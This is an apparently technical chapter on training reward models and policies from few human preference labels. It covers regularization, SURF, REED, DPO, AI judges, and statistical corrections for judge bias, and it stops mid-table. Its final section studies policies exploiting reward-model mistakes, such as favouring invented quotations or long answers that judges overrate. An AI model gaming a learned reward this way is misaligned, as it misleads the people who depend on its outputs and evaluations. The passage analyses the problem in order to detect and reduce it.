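A flexible reward model can match every answer in a set of a few hundred comparisons and still score new behaviour badly. Suppose the model's last layer has 512 weights and a team has 500 comparisons. Unless the pairs duplicate one another, some setting of those weights reproduces all 500 answers, even if the annotators chose by tossing coins. In that case, the model would be right on 100% of the training pairs and about 50% of new ones. The team can detect this failure, called overfitting, by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs, which it keeps out of training.

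Held-out labels contain mistakes too, so even a perfect model can't reach 100%. If the model picks the better item in a fraction $a$ of pairs and annotators do so in a fraction $q$, and their mistakes are independent, the model agrees with the labels at a rate of

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If annotators are right 90% of the time, a perfect model agrees with 90% of held-out labels, and a model that is right on 75% of pairs agrees with 70%. A model that agrees with 99% of its training labels has therefore memorised some of the annotators' mistakes.

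The held-out loss can give an earlier warning than accuracy. Suppose two models both agree with 70% of held-out labels, but one predicts every answer with 70% confidence and the other with 99%. Their average losses are 0.61 and 1.39. Predicting 50% every time gives 0.69, so the second model has a higher loss than a model that has learned nothing.

A random held-out set covers only the kinds of behaviour already in the dataset. To measure how accurate the reward model is on new behaviour, a team can test it on each new batch of comparisons before training on that batch.

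### Limiting what the model can fit

The usual remedy for overfitting is regularization, which discourages complicated fits. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights. For each reward model in their ensemble, they held out $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37%, and automatically adjusted the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. With 700 labels, each model trains on about 440 and uses the other 260 to set the penalty. Averaging several models, each trained on a different random sample, recovers some of the information lost by holding out labels.

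Ibarz and colleagues used one model instead of an ensemble. They restrained it further by adding random noise to the screen images, switching off random parts of the network during training, and penalising large predicted rewards. All these methods assume that a simple reward is more likely than a complicated one, so they can miss a rare but important feature. If only a few of the delivery robot's clips show it passing close to people, the penalty can push the weight on closeness towards zero.

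Both groups also treated 10% of answers as random, to limit the effect of careless clicks. Suppose the model scores the first clip 6 points above the second, and the annotator picks the second. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, this answer shifts the scores about as much as any single answer can. With the 10% assumption, the shift is only 4% as large. But the model also learns slowly when the annotator is right and the model's scores are badly wrong.

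A reward model can train a good policy without fitting its labels closely. In the racing game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues' reward model had a training loss that stayed at more than four times its theoretical minimum. Points accumulate with speed, so the simulated annotator often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because it scored a single point more. The model missed many of those differences but learned to penalize crashes, and the policy played well. A team can check whether a high loss comes from such close pairs by measuring held-out accuracy on them separately from clear ones.

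### Using the model's own confident predictions as labels

Unlabelled clips take almost no effort to collect, so several methods try to learn from them too. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label pairs of clips. If the model's predicted probability that one clip is better exceeds a threshold, SURF labels that clip as better and trains the model on that label.

The success of this method depends on calibration. A calibrated model that predicts answers with 97% confidence is right 97% of the time. Suppose a team has 100 human labels, 10 of them wrong, and 1,000 unlabelled pairs. With a threshold of 95%, the result might be:

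| | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs above the threshold | 200 | 500 |
| Accuracy on those pairs | 97% | 80% |
| Wrong labels added | 6 | 100 |
| Wrong labels in the whole set | 16 of 300 (5%) | 110 of 600 (18%) |

The overconfident model adds more labels, and more of them are wrong. Training on them then makes the model more confident in the same mistakes. Even the calibrated model may lose its calibration after several rounds, because the program records a 97% prediction as a certainty and training then pushes that prediction towards 100%.

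Park and colleagues used confidence thresholds of 99% and 99.9%. Of the four thresholds they compared on a walking task, only the 95% threshold did noticeably worse. Their annotator was a program that never erred, so near-certain predictions could be correct. If people err 10% of the time even on easy pairs, a calibrated prediction of their answers never exceeds 90%. Assuming that 10% of answers are random also caps predictions at 95%, so a team that combines this correction with a 99% threshold has to apply the threshold first, or no pair will pass.

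SURF also crops both clips in each labelled pair to the same shorter length, starting at random points, and keeps the original label. This assumes that small shifts don't change which clip is better. The assumption fails if a robot drops a cup in the last few steps and the crop removes them.

On a walking task with 100 labels, each technique improved on PEBBLE, and combining them worked best. In a window-opening task, SURF matched training on the true reward with 400 labels, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500 in its original experiments. The gains were largest with 50 or 100 labels.

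In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had less success using a different semi-supervised technique on unlabelled Atari screens. The technique trains a model to give consistent predictions for unlabelled data, but it hardly reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable. They suggested that one reason might be that rewards in Atari games change abruptly. Two screens may be nearly identical except that the ball has just passed the paddle in one, and a method that encourages similar scores for similar screens blurs that difference. A walking robot's reward usually changes more gradually, which may be why SURF worked better.

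### Starting from related tasks

A team that has already trained a robot on other tasks can start from those rewards. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrained a reward model on 10 robot-arm tasks and adapted it to new ones. Ordinary pretraining would look for one reward that fits all the old tasks as well as possible, which works badly when two tasks, such as opening and closing a window, want opposite things. Their method looks for a starting point from which a small adjustment fits any one of the tasks. If $\psi$ stands for the model's weights, $L_i$ for the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment, pretraining minimises

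$$\sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the model after one step of learning on task $i$, so pretraining favors weights that adapt quickly. On a new task, each time more answers arrive, the system restarts from the pretrained weights and adapts them to all the answers collected so far. This worked better than continuing from the most recently adapted weights.

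With a simulated annotator, the method solved almost all of six new tasks using a twentieth of PEBBLE's original labels. For opening a drawer, it used 1,250 labels instead of 25,000. But the pretraining used 6,000 artificial comparisons for each of 250 task variations, or 1.5 million in total, all computed from known rewards. People would need nearly 1,700 hours to supply that many at four seconds each. Nabail and colleagues therefore consider learning without pretrained models or earlier recordings a more realistic test of how efficiently a method uses feedback.

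The new task must also resemble the old ones. When a person trained the robot to close a door, pretraining seems to have steered it towards grasping the handle first, although slamming the arm into the door also works. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a very different task. On a real arm, pretraining brought the hand to an average of about 6 cm from the target, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. However, the researchers had defined success as coming within 2.5 cm.

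General-purpose pretraining seems to help less. Ibarz and colleagues reused layers from a network trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs, which saved a few labels in some games but made no significant difference overall. Such photographs have little in common with Atari screens, so this result doesn't rule out transfer between closely related tasks. They also tried copying layers from the policy into the reward model, but this destabilised training.

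### Features that predict what happens next

A team without related tasks still has recordings of the robot's own behaviour. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, used these to train the lower layers of the reward model. Their method, REED, works in three steps:

1. One network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers.
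2. A second, very simple network uses that list to predict a description of the next state. Training on every recorded step improves the prediction, so the list comes to describe what the action leads to.
3. A single linear layer turns the same list into a reward, and only this step needs human comparisons.

REED assumes that people judge outcomes, so actions with similar effects should get similar rewards. If two different leg movements both make the robot fall, a label against one should also lower the predicted reward for the other. Forward-backward representations similarly learn features from unlabelled recordings, but REED keeps updating its features as the policy gathers experience.

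Metcalf and colleagues added two versions of REED to PEBBLE and tested each with a simulated annotator. The table shows the average score during training as a share of the score with the true reward. Meta-Reward-Net is a rival method that also uses the policy's performance to update the reward model.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, contrastive | REED, distillation | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
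| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 | Collapsed | 0.40 | 0.35 |
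| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 | Collapsed | 0.25 | 0.22 |

According to the abstract, REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500 on the three walking and running tasks. By the measure in the table, this is true against PEBBLE only for four-legged walking. The abstract also gives REED's score on that task as 83% of the true-reward score, but the table lists that figure for Meta-Reward-Net and 65% for the better version of REED. With 50 labels, REED still improves on PEBBLE by a large margin, at least in its better version on each task.

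In step 2, a network can predict the next state perfectly by describing every state with the same numbers. This probably caused the collapses on the robot-arm tasks. The contrastive version prevents this by also requiring the network to tell the true next state from other states, and it worked on both tasks.

In another group's tests, also shown in the table, SURF helped in all three walking and running tasks with 50 labels, but with 500 it did much worse than plain PEBBLE at running. A team with more than a few dozen labels should compare SURF with ordinary training before relying on it.

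### Assumptions about the shape of the reward

A designer can also build in beliefs about the reward itself. Verma and Metcalf (2022) introduced PRIOR in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. The method estimates which moments in a clip mattered to the annotator. One extra network predicts the end of a clip from its earlier states, and another predicts the annotator's answer from both clips together. PRIOR measures how much these predictions depend on each state and pushes the reward model to give each state a matching share of the reward. This assumes that the states most useful for prediction are the ones people care about, but a corridor that every route passes through may be useful for prediction and irrelevant to the goal.

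In a preliminary test on an 8-by-8 grid, with an error-free program as the annotator, PRIOR needed 40 comparisons to learn a suitable reward and PEBBLE needed 96. The goal was to reach a corner quickly, so a suitable reward is negative everywhere and less negative near the corner. If it were positive, the policy could collect more reward by wandering around. But comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the sign, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which clip scores higher. When the researchers fixed the sign by forcing all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, both methods found the best route with 40 comparisons.

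### Training the policy without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, avoids fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

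$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

The formula also works in reverse. Given any policy $\pi$, the reward for which it would be the best policy is

$$r(x,y) = \eta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels. The predicted chance that a person prefers response $y^+$ to $y^-$ is then $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, with

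$$\Delta = \eta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. At the start $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, so every prediction is 50%. If $\eta$ is 0.1, a prediction of 73% requires the two logarithms to differ by 10. For responses of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), making each token about 2.5% more likely in the preferred response and 2.5% less likely in the other produces this difference.

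With few labels, the main advantage of DPO is that less can go wrong, because the team doesn't have to train a reward model, generate new responses during training or run a reinforcement learning algorithm that may be unstable. But DPO can still overfit. If each pair has one label, the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so long training can move the policy far from $\pi_0$ based on only a few labels. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses. If the probability of the preferred response falls from 1% to 0.5% and that of the other falls from 1% to 0.1%, the loss improves although both responses have become less likely, and the probability they lost may go to worse responses.

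A reward model can score responses that nobody has labelled. With 500 comparisons, standard DPO trains on at most 1,000 responses, while a reward model fitted to the same comparisons can score 50,000 new ones as the policy changes. The team can also check the reward model on held-out pairs before using it to train the policy. Overfitting reduces the benefit of scoring new responses because it makes the reward model judge them less accurately.

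Recent experiments give only indirect evidence for choosing between DPO and a separate reward model. In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues' summarising model got worse after DPO training on 230 comparisons, so using the simpler method doesn't remove the danger of a small dataset. Part of Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving came from unlabelled responses that a reward model scored, but part came from labelling the current policy's responses, which also works with DPO. Neither result comes from comparing the two methods on the same few hundred human labels.

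If new responses are easy to generate and the reward model does well on the newest held-out pairs, it is probably a better choice than DPO because it can score those responses. If it does little better than chance on those pairs, the policy will mostly learn the reward model's mistakes from the extra responses. A short DPO run from a good starting policy is then less risky, though collecting more labels may be better than either.

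### A second opinion or a new pair

Wrong labels hurt every method here. In a small test by Hejna and Sadigh, four people each gave 48 comparisons to train a simulated arm, and performance declined when a person's answers matched the true reward less than 75% of the time. The program tended to choose pairs on which its reward models disagreed, and these often looked identical to people. The researchers let people skip such pairs instead of guessing.

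A team can also ask several people about the same pair. Suppose it can collect 900 answers, annotators make independent mistakes, and both answers to each pair are equally likely beforehand. The table compares the total information from two ways of allocating the 900 answers across pairs.

| Annotators' accuracy | 900 pairs, one answer each | 300 pairs, three answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26 bits | 25 bits |
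| 75% | 170 bits | 134 bits |
| 90% | 478 bits | 259 bits |

New pairs are better than repeated answers in every row. At 75% accuracy, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, but the second and third answers partly repeat the first. New pairs also show the model more kinds of behaviour. Repeated answers are almost as good when annotators are barely better than chance, or when a new pair takes much more time or money to produce than an answer, such as when a real robot needs five minutes to record it.

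A second opinion can still be worthwhile when a label looks wrong. Suppose a calibrated model is 95% sure that the first response is better, but an annotator who is right 90% of the time picks the second. The model's odds of 19 to 1 for the first response and the annotator's 9 to 1 for the second combine to about 2 to 1 that the label is wrong. A second annotator's answer then provides 0.47 bits of information about which response is better. An answer provides 0.36 bits for a new pair where the model is 80% sure, and 0.53 bits for one where it is 50% sure. Relabeling the disputed pair is therefore more informative than labeling a typical new pair, but less informative than labeling the most uncertain one. If the model is overconfident, the calculation overstates the chance that the label is wrong.

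The team should also have two people label the same small random sample, perhaps 100 pairs out of 1,000. If they often disagree even on pairs where one item is clearly better, the assumed error rate should be higher. They may also disagree because they want different things, which the team can investigate by asking for their reasons. When annotators disagree about a pair, the team should train on all their answers, not just the majority's. A two-to-one vote then becomes a target of 67%, so the model learns that the pair is close.

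Asking more labelers doesn't correct a mistake they all make. The contractors who marked the agent down for dying in Montezuma's Revenge might have agreed with one another every time. Clearer instructions would have helped more than asking a third person to label each example.

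## Using AI judges to stretch human labels

A language model can label a comparison for about a tenth of a cent. A team that buys 1,000 human labels can therefore have an AI judge label another 100,000 pairs for less than a tenth of what the human labels cost. The benefit depends on how often the judge agrees with people and how the team uses its human labels.

### How an AI judge labels a pair

1. The developer writes down what makes a response good. This can be a few general principles, such as "prefer the response that reveals less private information", or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one kind of task.
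2. A program puts these instructions into the judge's prompt with the two responses, and often adds a few pairs that people have already labelled.
3. The judge picks a response or scores both. The program may then swap the order and ask again, because judges tend to favour whichever response comes first.
4. The label goes into training as a human one would, either to fit a reward model or to train the policy by DPO.

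Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* made the approach well known in 2022. A language model used a short list of written principles to judge which of two responses was less harmful, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Training on a model's judgments in this way is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Recent projects give the judge more human guidance. For the Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues gave AI judges nearly the same guideline as the human annotators, plus up to eight labelled examples. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) covers longer tasks, in which a model plans and takes a series of actions. Three judges score each attempt from 1 to 5 under a rubric for that type of task, and the researchers take the median. A separate judge then compares the two attempts in each pair, and the researchers discard the pair if this comparison conflicts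 with the scores. No model judges its own attempts, and two people check a sample of the pairs.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses a few human annotations per prompt to score any number of new responses. For each training prompt, two to six people compare two responses, mark what each one leaked or left out, and explain their choice. An AI judge reads these notes when it scores new responses to the same prompt. In a second version, a reward model learns from all the annotations and then scores responses without seeing the notes.

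The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label about 26,000 German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. Given a single overall question, it flagged 30.2% of them. When asked first whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively, it flagged 21.8%. Classifiers trained on the two-question labels outperformed classifiers trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost, but the single-question labels did not give this advantage. People also struggled with a single question, agreeing only slightly more than chance in a pilot. The classifiers were tested on comments that several people had labelled, so an AI judge's biases couldn't have inflated their scores. But classifying comments is simpler than training a policy.

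### Human and synthetic comparisons at the same price

Banerjee and colleagues tested how well a language model can be trained on a fixed budget. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) and two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising forum posts. The human comparisons came from existing datasets, mainly HelpSteer3 and Stanford Human Preferences for helpfulness and TL;DR for summaries.

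For the synthetic data, a small Llama-based model wrote conversations and posts in the role of randomly chosen people, and two candidate responses to each. Another open model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label. Each pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarising, nearly all of it for the repeated judging. For example, the helpfulness conversations cost $16 to write and $1,053 to judge. A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time, so using one vote per pair would have made the data about 20 times cheaper and the labels somewhat noisier.

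Human and synthetic data each had budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and human data also had a budget of $13,000. $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, measured how often each trained model's response beat a reference response on 2,048 test prompts.

| Data | Helpfulness | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, up to $1,000 | Most of the gain within a few hundred dollars, then level or falling | Most of the gain within $100, then level or slightly falling |
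| Human, up to $1,000 | Close to the untrained model with HelpSteer3 | Little change for Olmo and Llama; Qwen gets worse |
| Human, $13,000 | Above the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, below it for Olmo | Below the best synthetic result for all three |

Human data never outperformed synthetic data at equal cost. On helpfulness, it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models somewhere between $1,000 and $13,000, but the experiment included no budgets in between. The abstract describes the human budget as roughly two orders of magnitude larger, but $13,000 is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data did well.

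Buying more synthetic data eventually hurt performance. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Counting unfinished responses costs almost nothing, so a team can do it at every checkpoint and run a full evaluation if the share jumps.

The price of $1.30 per human comparison is only an estimate, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. At any price above 4 cents each, 10,000 comparisons would cost more than $400.

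The experiment is less informative about the labels themselves. A few hundred dollars buys 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic summarising pairs, so synthetic data did better even when the number of pairs was broadly similar. But the AI labels may not be the reason, because the synthetic pairs also contained new responses from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while the TL;DR summaries date from 2020. The first stage of training taught the policy to copy the preferred responses. Having people and an AI judge label the same pairs would separate the effect of the labels from that of the responses.

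The AI judge that scored the results may also have introduced error. Two researchers each labelled the same 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness and 78% and 66% of the time on summaries, about as often as they agreed with each other. This agreement is reasonable, but the sample is too small to show whether the judge's mistakes favoured models trained on synthetic data.

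Models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers, so a preference for long answers doesn't explain the result. On summaries, the judge could have been biased toward short answers instead. Under its rubric, it had to prioritize conciseness and ignore whether a summary sounded human. Summaries averaged 92 tokens from models trained on synthetic data and 213 from models trained on human data.

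Banerjee and colleagues also spent $13,000 on mixtures, with 95% to 99% of it going to human data. On helpfulness, this gave between 1.3 and 6.7 synthetic pairs for every human one. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama on summaries, the mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons, while human data won 59% and the best synthetic dataset won 72%. These mixtures used human labels on whichever pairs happened to have them and didn't target the AI judge's mistakes.

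### Sending people the pairs the judge got wrong

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs. It is right on 95% of the 7,000 easy ones and 60% of the 3,000 hard ones, so 1,550 labels are wrong. People who never err would correct about 78 mistakes by relabeling 500 random pairs, but 200 by relabeling 500 hard ones. It is difficult to find the hard pairs without knowing the right answers. In a 2025 workshop talk, *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin describes this problem as routing each pair to either a human or an AI annotator.

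Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find likely mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. The program calculates each pair's margin, which is how far the response GPT-4o preferred scores above the other one.
3. A large positive margin suggests that the label fits a consistent pattern, so the program keeps it. A very negative margin suggests a mistake, so the program reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs between these extremes, starting next to the reversed ones.
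4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with large margins. The process then starts again from step 2.

Xu and colleagues avoid using human labels in the middle of the range, where they expect the AI labels to be right only slightly more than half the time.

They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and on TL;DR. To save labels, they ran it on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. People labeled 6% of the first dataset and 7% of the second, or about a quarter of the pairs in each subset. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on the first dataset and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the second. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs added only one or two percentage points.

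They then trained a policy by DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often its responses beat those of the model before DPO:

| Labels | Anthropic comparisons | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting helped only in combination with how the method used the human labels. In one test on the Anthropic data, five rounds without human labels left accuracy at 75.7%. Adding human labels without repeating them or removing doubtful AI labels gave 75.8%, and the full method gave 87.7%. A few thousand corrections have little effect among many more uncorrected AI labels if every label counts equally. This may also be part of why the mixtures of Banerjee and colleagues did badly.

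The accuracy figures are surprisingly high for human data. Annotators reportedly agreed only 63% of the time on the Anthropic helpfulness comparisons, so even a perfect reward model should match only about 75% of the labels. A match of nearly 90% suggests that the labels in this test were much more consistent than ordinary crowdworkers' answers. The gain should be smaller for a team with noisier annotators.

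The method also has trouble with consistent bias. If GPT-4o always preferred the longer response, the reward model would learn that preference and give those labels large positive margins, so the program would keep them as reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the pairs with the largest margins, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 50 pairs out of 50,000. Such a sample would reveal a badly written prompt but could miss a bias that affects one label in 20.

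### Correcting a win rate with a small human sample

Comparing labels from people and the AI judge on the same random sample of pairs reveals the judge's consistent bias. Suppose a team wants to know how often people would prefer its new policy to the old one. The AI judge prefers the new policy in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On another 200 random pairs, the judge prefers it in 61% and people in 54%. The judge therefore overrates the new policy by about 7 points, so the team subtracts 7 points from the original 60% to get a corrected estimate of 53%.

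This technique is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse a general form of it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar J_{\text{large}} - \bar J_{\text{small}}\big)$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{small}}$ is the human win rate on the small sample, and $\bar J_{\text{small}}$ and $\bar J_{\text{large}}$ are the judge's win rates on the small and large samples. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives $54 + (60 - 61) = 53$, as above. With $\lambda = 0$, it gives the human win rate alone, $54$.

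The correction removes the judge's average bias, but its precision is limited by the 200 human labels. With $\lambda = 1$, $n$ pairs in the large sample and $m$ in the small one, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{D - b^2}{m}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the new policy, $D$ is the share on which the judge and people disagree, and $b$ is the judge's average bias. With 10,000 pairs, the first term is tiny. If they disagree on 25% of pairs, the second is $(0.25 - 0.0049)/200$, or about 0.0012. The 95% margin of error is then 6.9 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 60%. The new policy might even be worse than the old one.

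The 200 human labels alone give 54% with the same margin of 6.9 points, so the 10,000 AI labels have added nothing. When two policies are nearly equal, the plain correction helps only if the judge and people disagree on fewer than about a quarter of the pairs. Choosing $\lambda$ to minimise the variance avoids this problem. The table gives the margin of error for the same example at three rates of disagreement:

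| Judge and people disagree on | 200 human labels alone | Plain correction ($\lambda = 1$) | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs | ±6.9 points | ±4.4 | ±4.2 |
| 25% of pairs | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 | ±6.0 |
| 32% of pairs | ±6.9 points | ±7.8 | ±6.5 |

The last row is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), AI labels matched human preferences on 68% of 5,360 comparisons involving one version of GPT-4. At 25% disagreement, the best $\lambda$ is about one half, and the estimate becomes 53.5%. Reaching a margin of 3 points would take about 820 human labels with the judge and 1,060 without it. A judge of this quality saves about a fifth of the human labels, much less than the difference in price might suggest.

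The technique seems to work better when the task has clear right answers. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used it to rank models on three sets of difficult questions, including science and mathematics, with correct labels for only 5% of the data. On two of the sets, the rankings had correlations of 0.77 and 0.79 with the true ranking. Across all three, 89–95% of the intervals contained the true value.

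The small sample has to be random, like the pairs used to test a reward model, so labels from a routing system can't go directly into the formula. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work on AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier answers, and develops a method for cases where it does. A simpler option is to set aside a few hundred random pairs before routing begins.

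### Applying the correction during training

The same idea can correct the training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, train a policy by DPO on

$$L = L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large}} - \big(L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{small}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{small}}\big)$$

The first term is the average loss on a large set with AI labels. The bracket is the difference between the loss with AI labels and the loss with human labels on a small set that has both. A pair contributes zero to the bracket if its two labels match; otherwise, the correction pushes the policy towards the human answer. If the small set's responses came from a different model, each pair gets a weight to make the two sets comparable.

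With 10,000 AI labels and 200 human ones, each human-labeled pair counts 50 times as much as an AI-labeled pair. Human labels therefore have a real influence, unlike in a simple mixture, but a careless human answer also does 50 times as much damage.

Xia and colleagues trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They reversed 40% of the reference labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, and restored the correct answer on 20% of the pairs. A model trained on this mixture with ordinary DPO beat the starting model 83.9% of the time. A corrected version of DPO raised this to 93.3%, compared with 96.1% when every label was correct. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction for image-generating models matched or exceeded training on human labels alone.

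The film review test doesn't show that the method can remove a real judge's biases. Random reversals don't favour long responses or a particular style, and the reference labels came from GPT-4o-mini, not people. A harder test would reverse labels only where the shorter response is better and check whether 200 human answers are enough to reveal the pattern.

### When the errors are all alike

Suppose a judge picks the wrong response in 10% of pairs. If the mistakes are random, a reward model trained on enough labels can still learn the right ranking, because most labels for any kind of pair are correct. If every mistake favours the longer response, the reward model learns to reward length, and more labels from that judge won't correct this. Asking the judge about the same pair many times doesn't help either, because it will usually make the same mistake.

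Xia and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour long answers, answers shown first and answers from models similar to themselves. Swapping the order of the answers deals with the position bias. Using judges from several companies may reduce the bias towards similar models, but those judges can all still favour long answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore had three people as well as four AI judges compare responses to 150 prompts from before and after training, and recorded each group's majority separately. If the AI judges favoured the trained policy much more than the people did, the policy might have learned to produce what AI judges prefer.

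AI labels also depend on earlier human work, because developers usually train judge models on human demonstrations and comparisons. The price of an AI label doesn't show what that work cost. A judge may therefore reproduce the preferences of the people who trained it. This is useful for a general assistant, but a hospital or law firm may want something different. Xu and colleagues assume this difference and treat the judge's labels as a rough first estimate of what a particular customer wants.

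Human labels can be consistently wrong too. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, students marked the opinions in restaurant reviews, and two of them misread the guidelines in the same way. They recorded a neutral opinion about every topic a review didn't mention, instead of leaving those topics blank. Three students labelled each text, so two who made the same mistake could outvote the third.

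The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has a larger problem because it infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, which jokes and early visibility also raise. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, training on it made all three models worse, even after standard data cleaning. Training on HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared an assistant's responses under explicit guidelines, produced steady improvement.

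One advantage of using people is that their mistakes differ more than a single model's. In the study of TikTok comments, an expert agreed with the crowdworkers' majority on 88% of a sample, and on 96% of the comments where the crowdworkers were unanimous. Disagreement between people therefore shows where a label is doubtful. It can also reflect different preferences, and Pyatkin argues that it often does.

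All the corrections here assume that the human answers are correct. If the 200 people in the win-rate example had also favoured long responses, the formula would have moved the estimate towards their bias and reported the same margin of error. A team that buys only a few hundred human labels can afford to choose its annotators carefully, give them time, and have two people judge each pair. At $9 per judgment, this costs $3,600 for 200 pairs. The same money would buy about 2,800 ordinary crowdworker comparisons, but the crowdworkers might share a misunderstanding that nobody would notice.

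## Training on the learned reward and checking the result

Training moves a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including some behaviour that it scores highly by mistake. A reward model fitted to few labels makes more and larger mistakes, so the policy has more to exploit. Detecting this exploitation takes new human judgments, because the learned score contains the same mistakes.

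### Why the best-scoring response disappoints

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest learned score. For example, the true quality of 100 responses might follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen response appears to have a quality of about 3.5.

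On average it is worth only 1.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error both have mean zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the quality and the error. Here they are equal, so half of the winner's score is luck.

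In the linear case, a quarter of the labels doubles the error and four times the labels halves it. The table shows what this does to the best of 100:

| Labels | Standard deviation of the error | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| As in the example | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Four times as many | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With fewer labels, the winner looks better and is worse.

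In this example, choosing from more candidates still does no harm. The best of 10,000 responses appears to be worth 5.4 and is worth 2.7. Quality starts to fall only if the errors are different in unusual responses. For instance, one response in 1,000 might contain an invented quotation that the reward model scores above every ordinary response, although its true quality is −5:

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the quotation | Average true quality of the winner |
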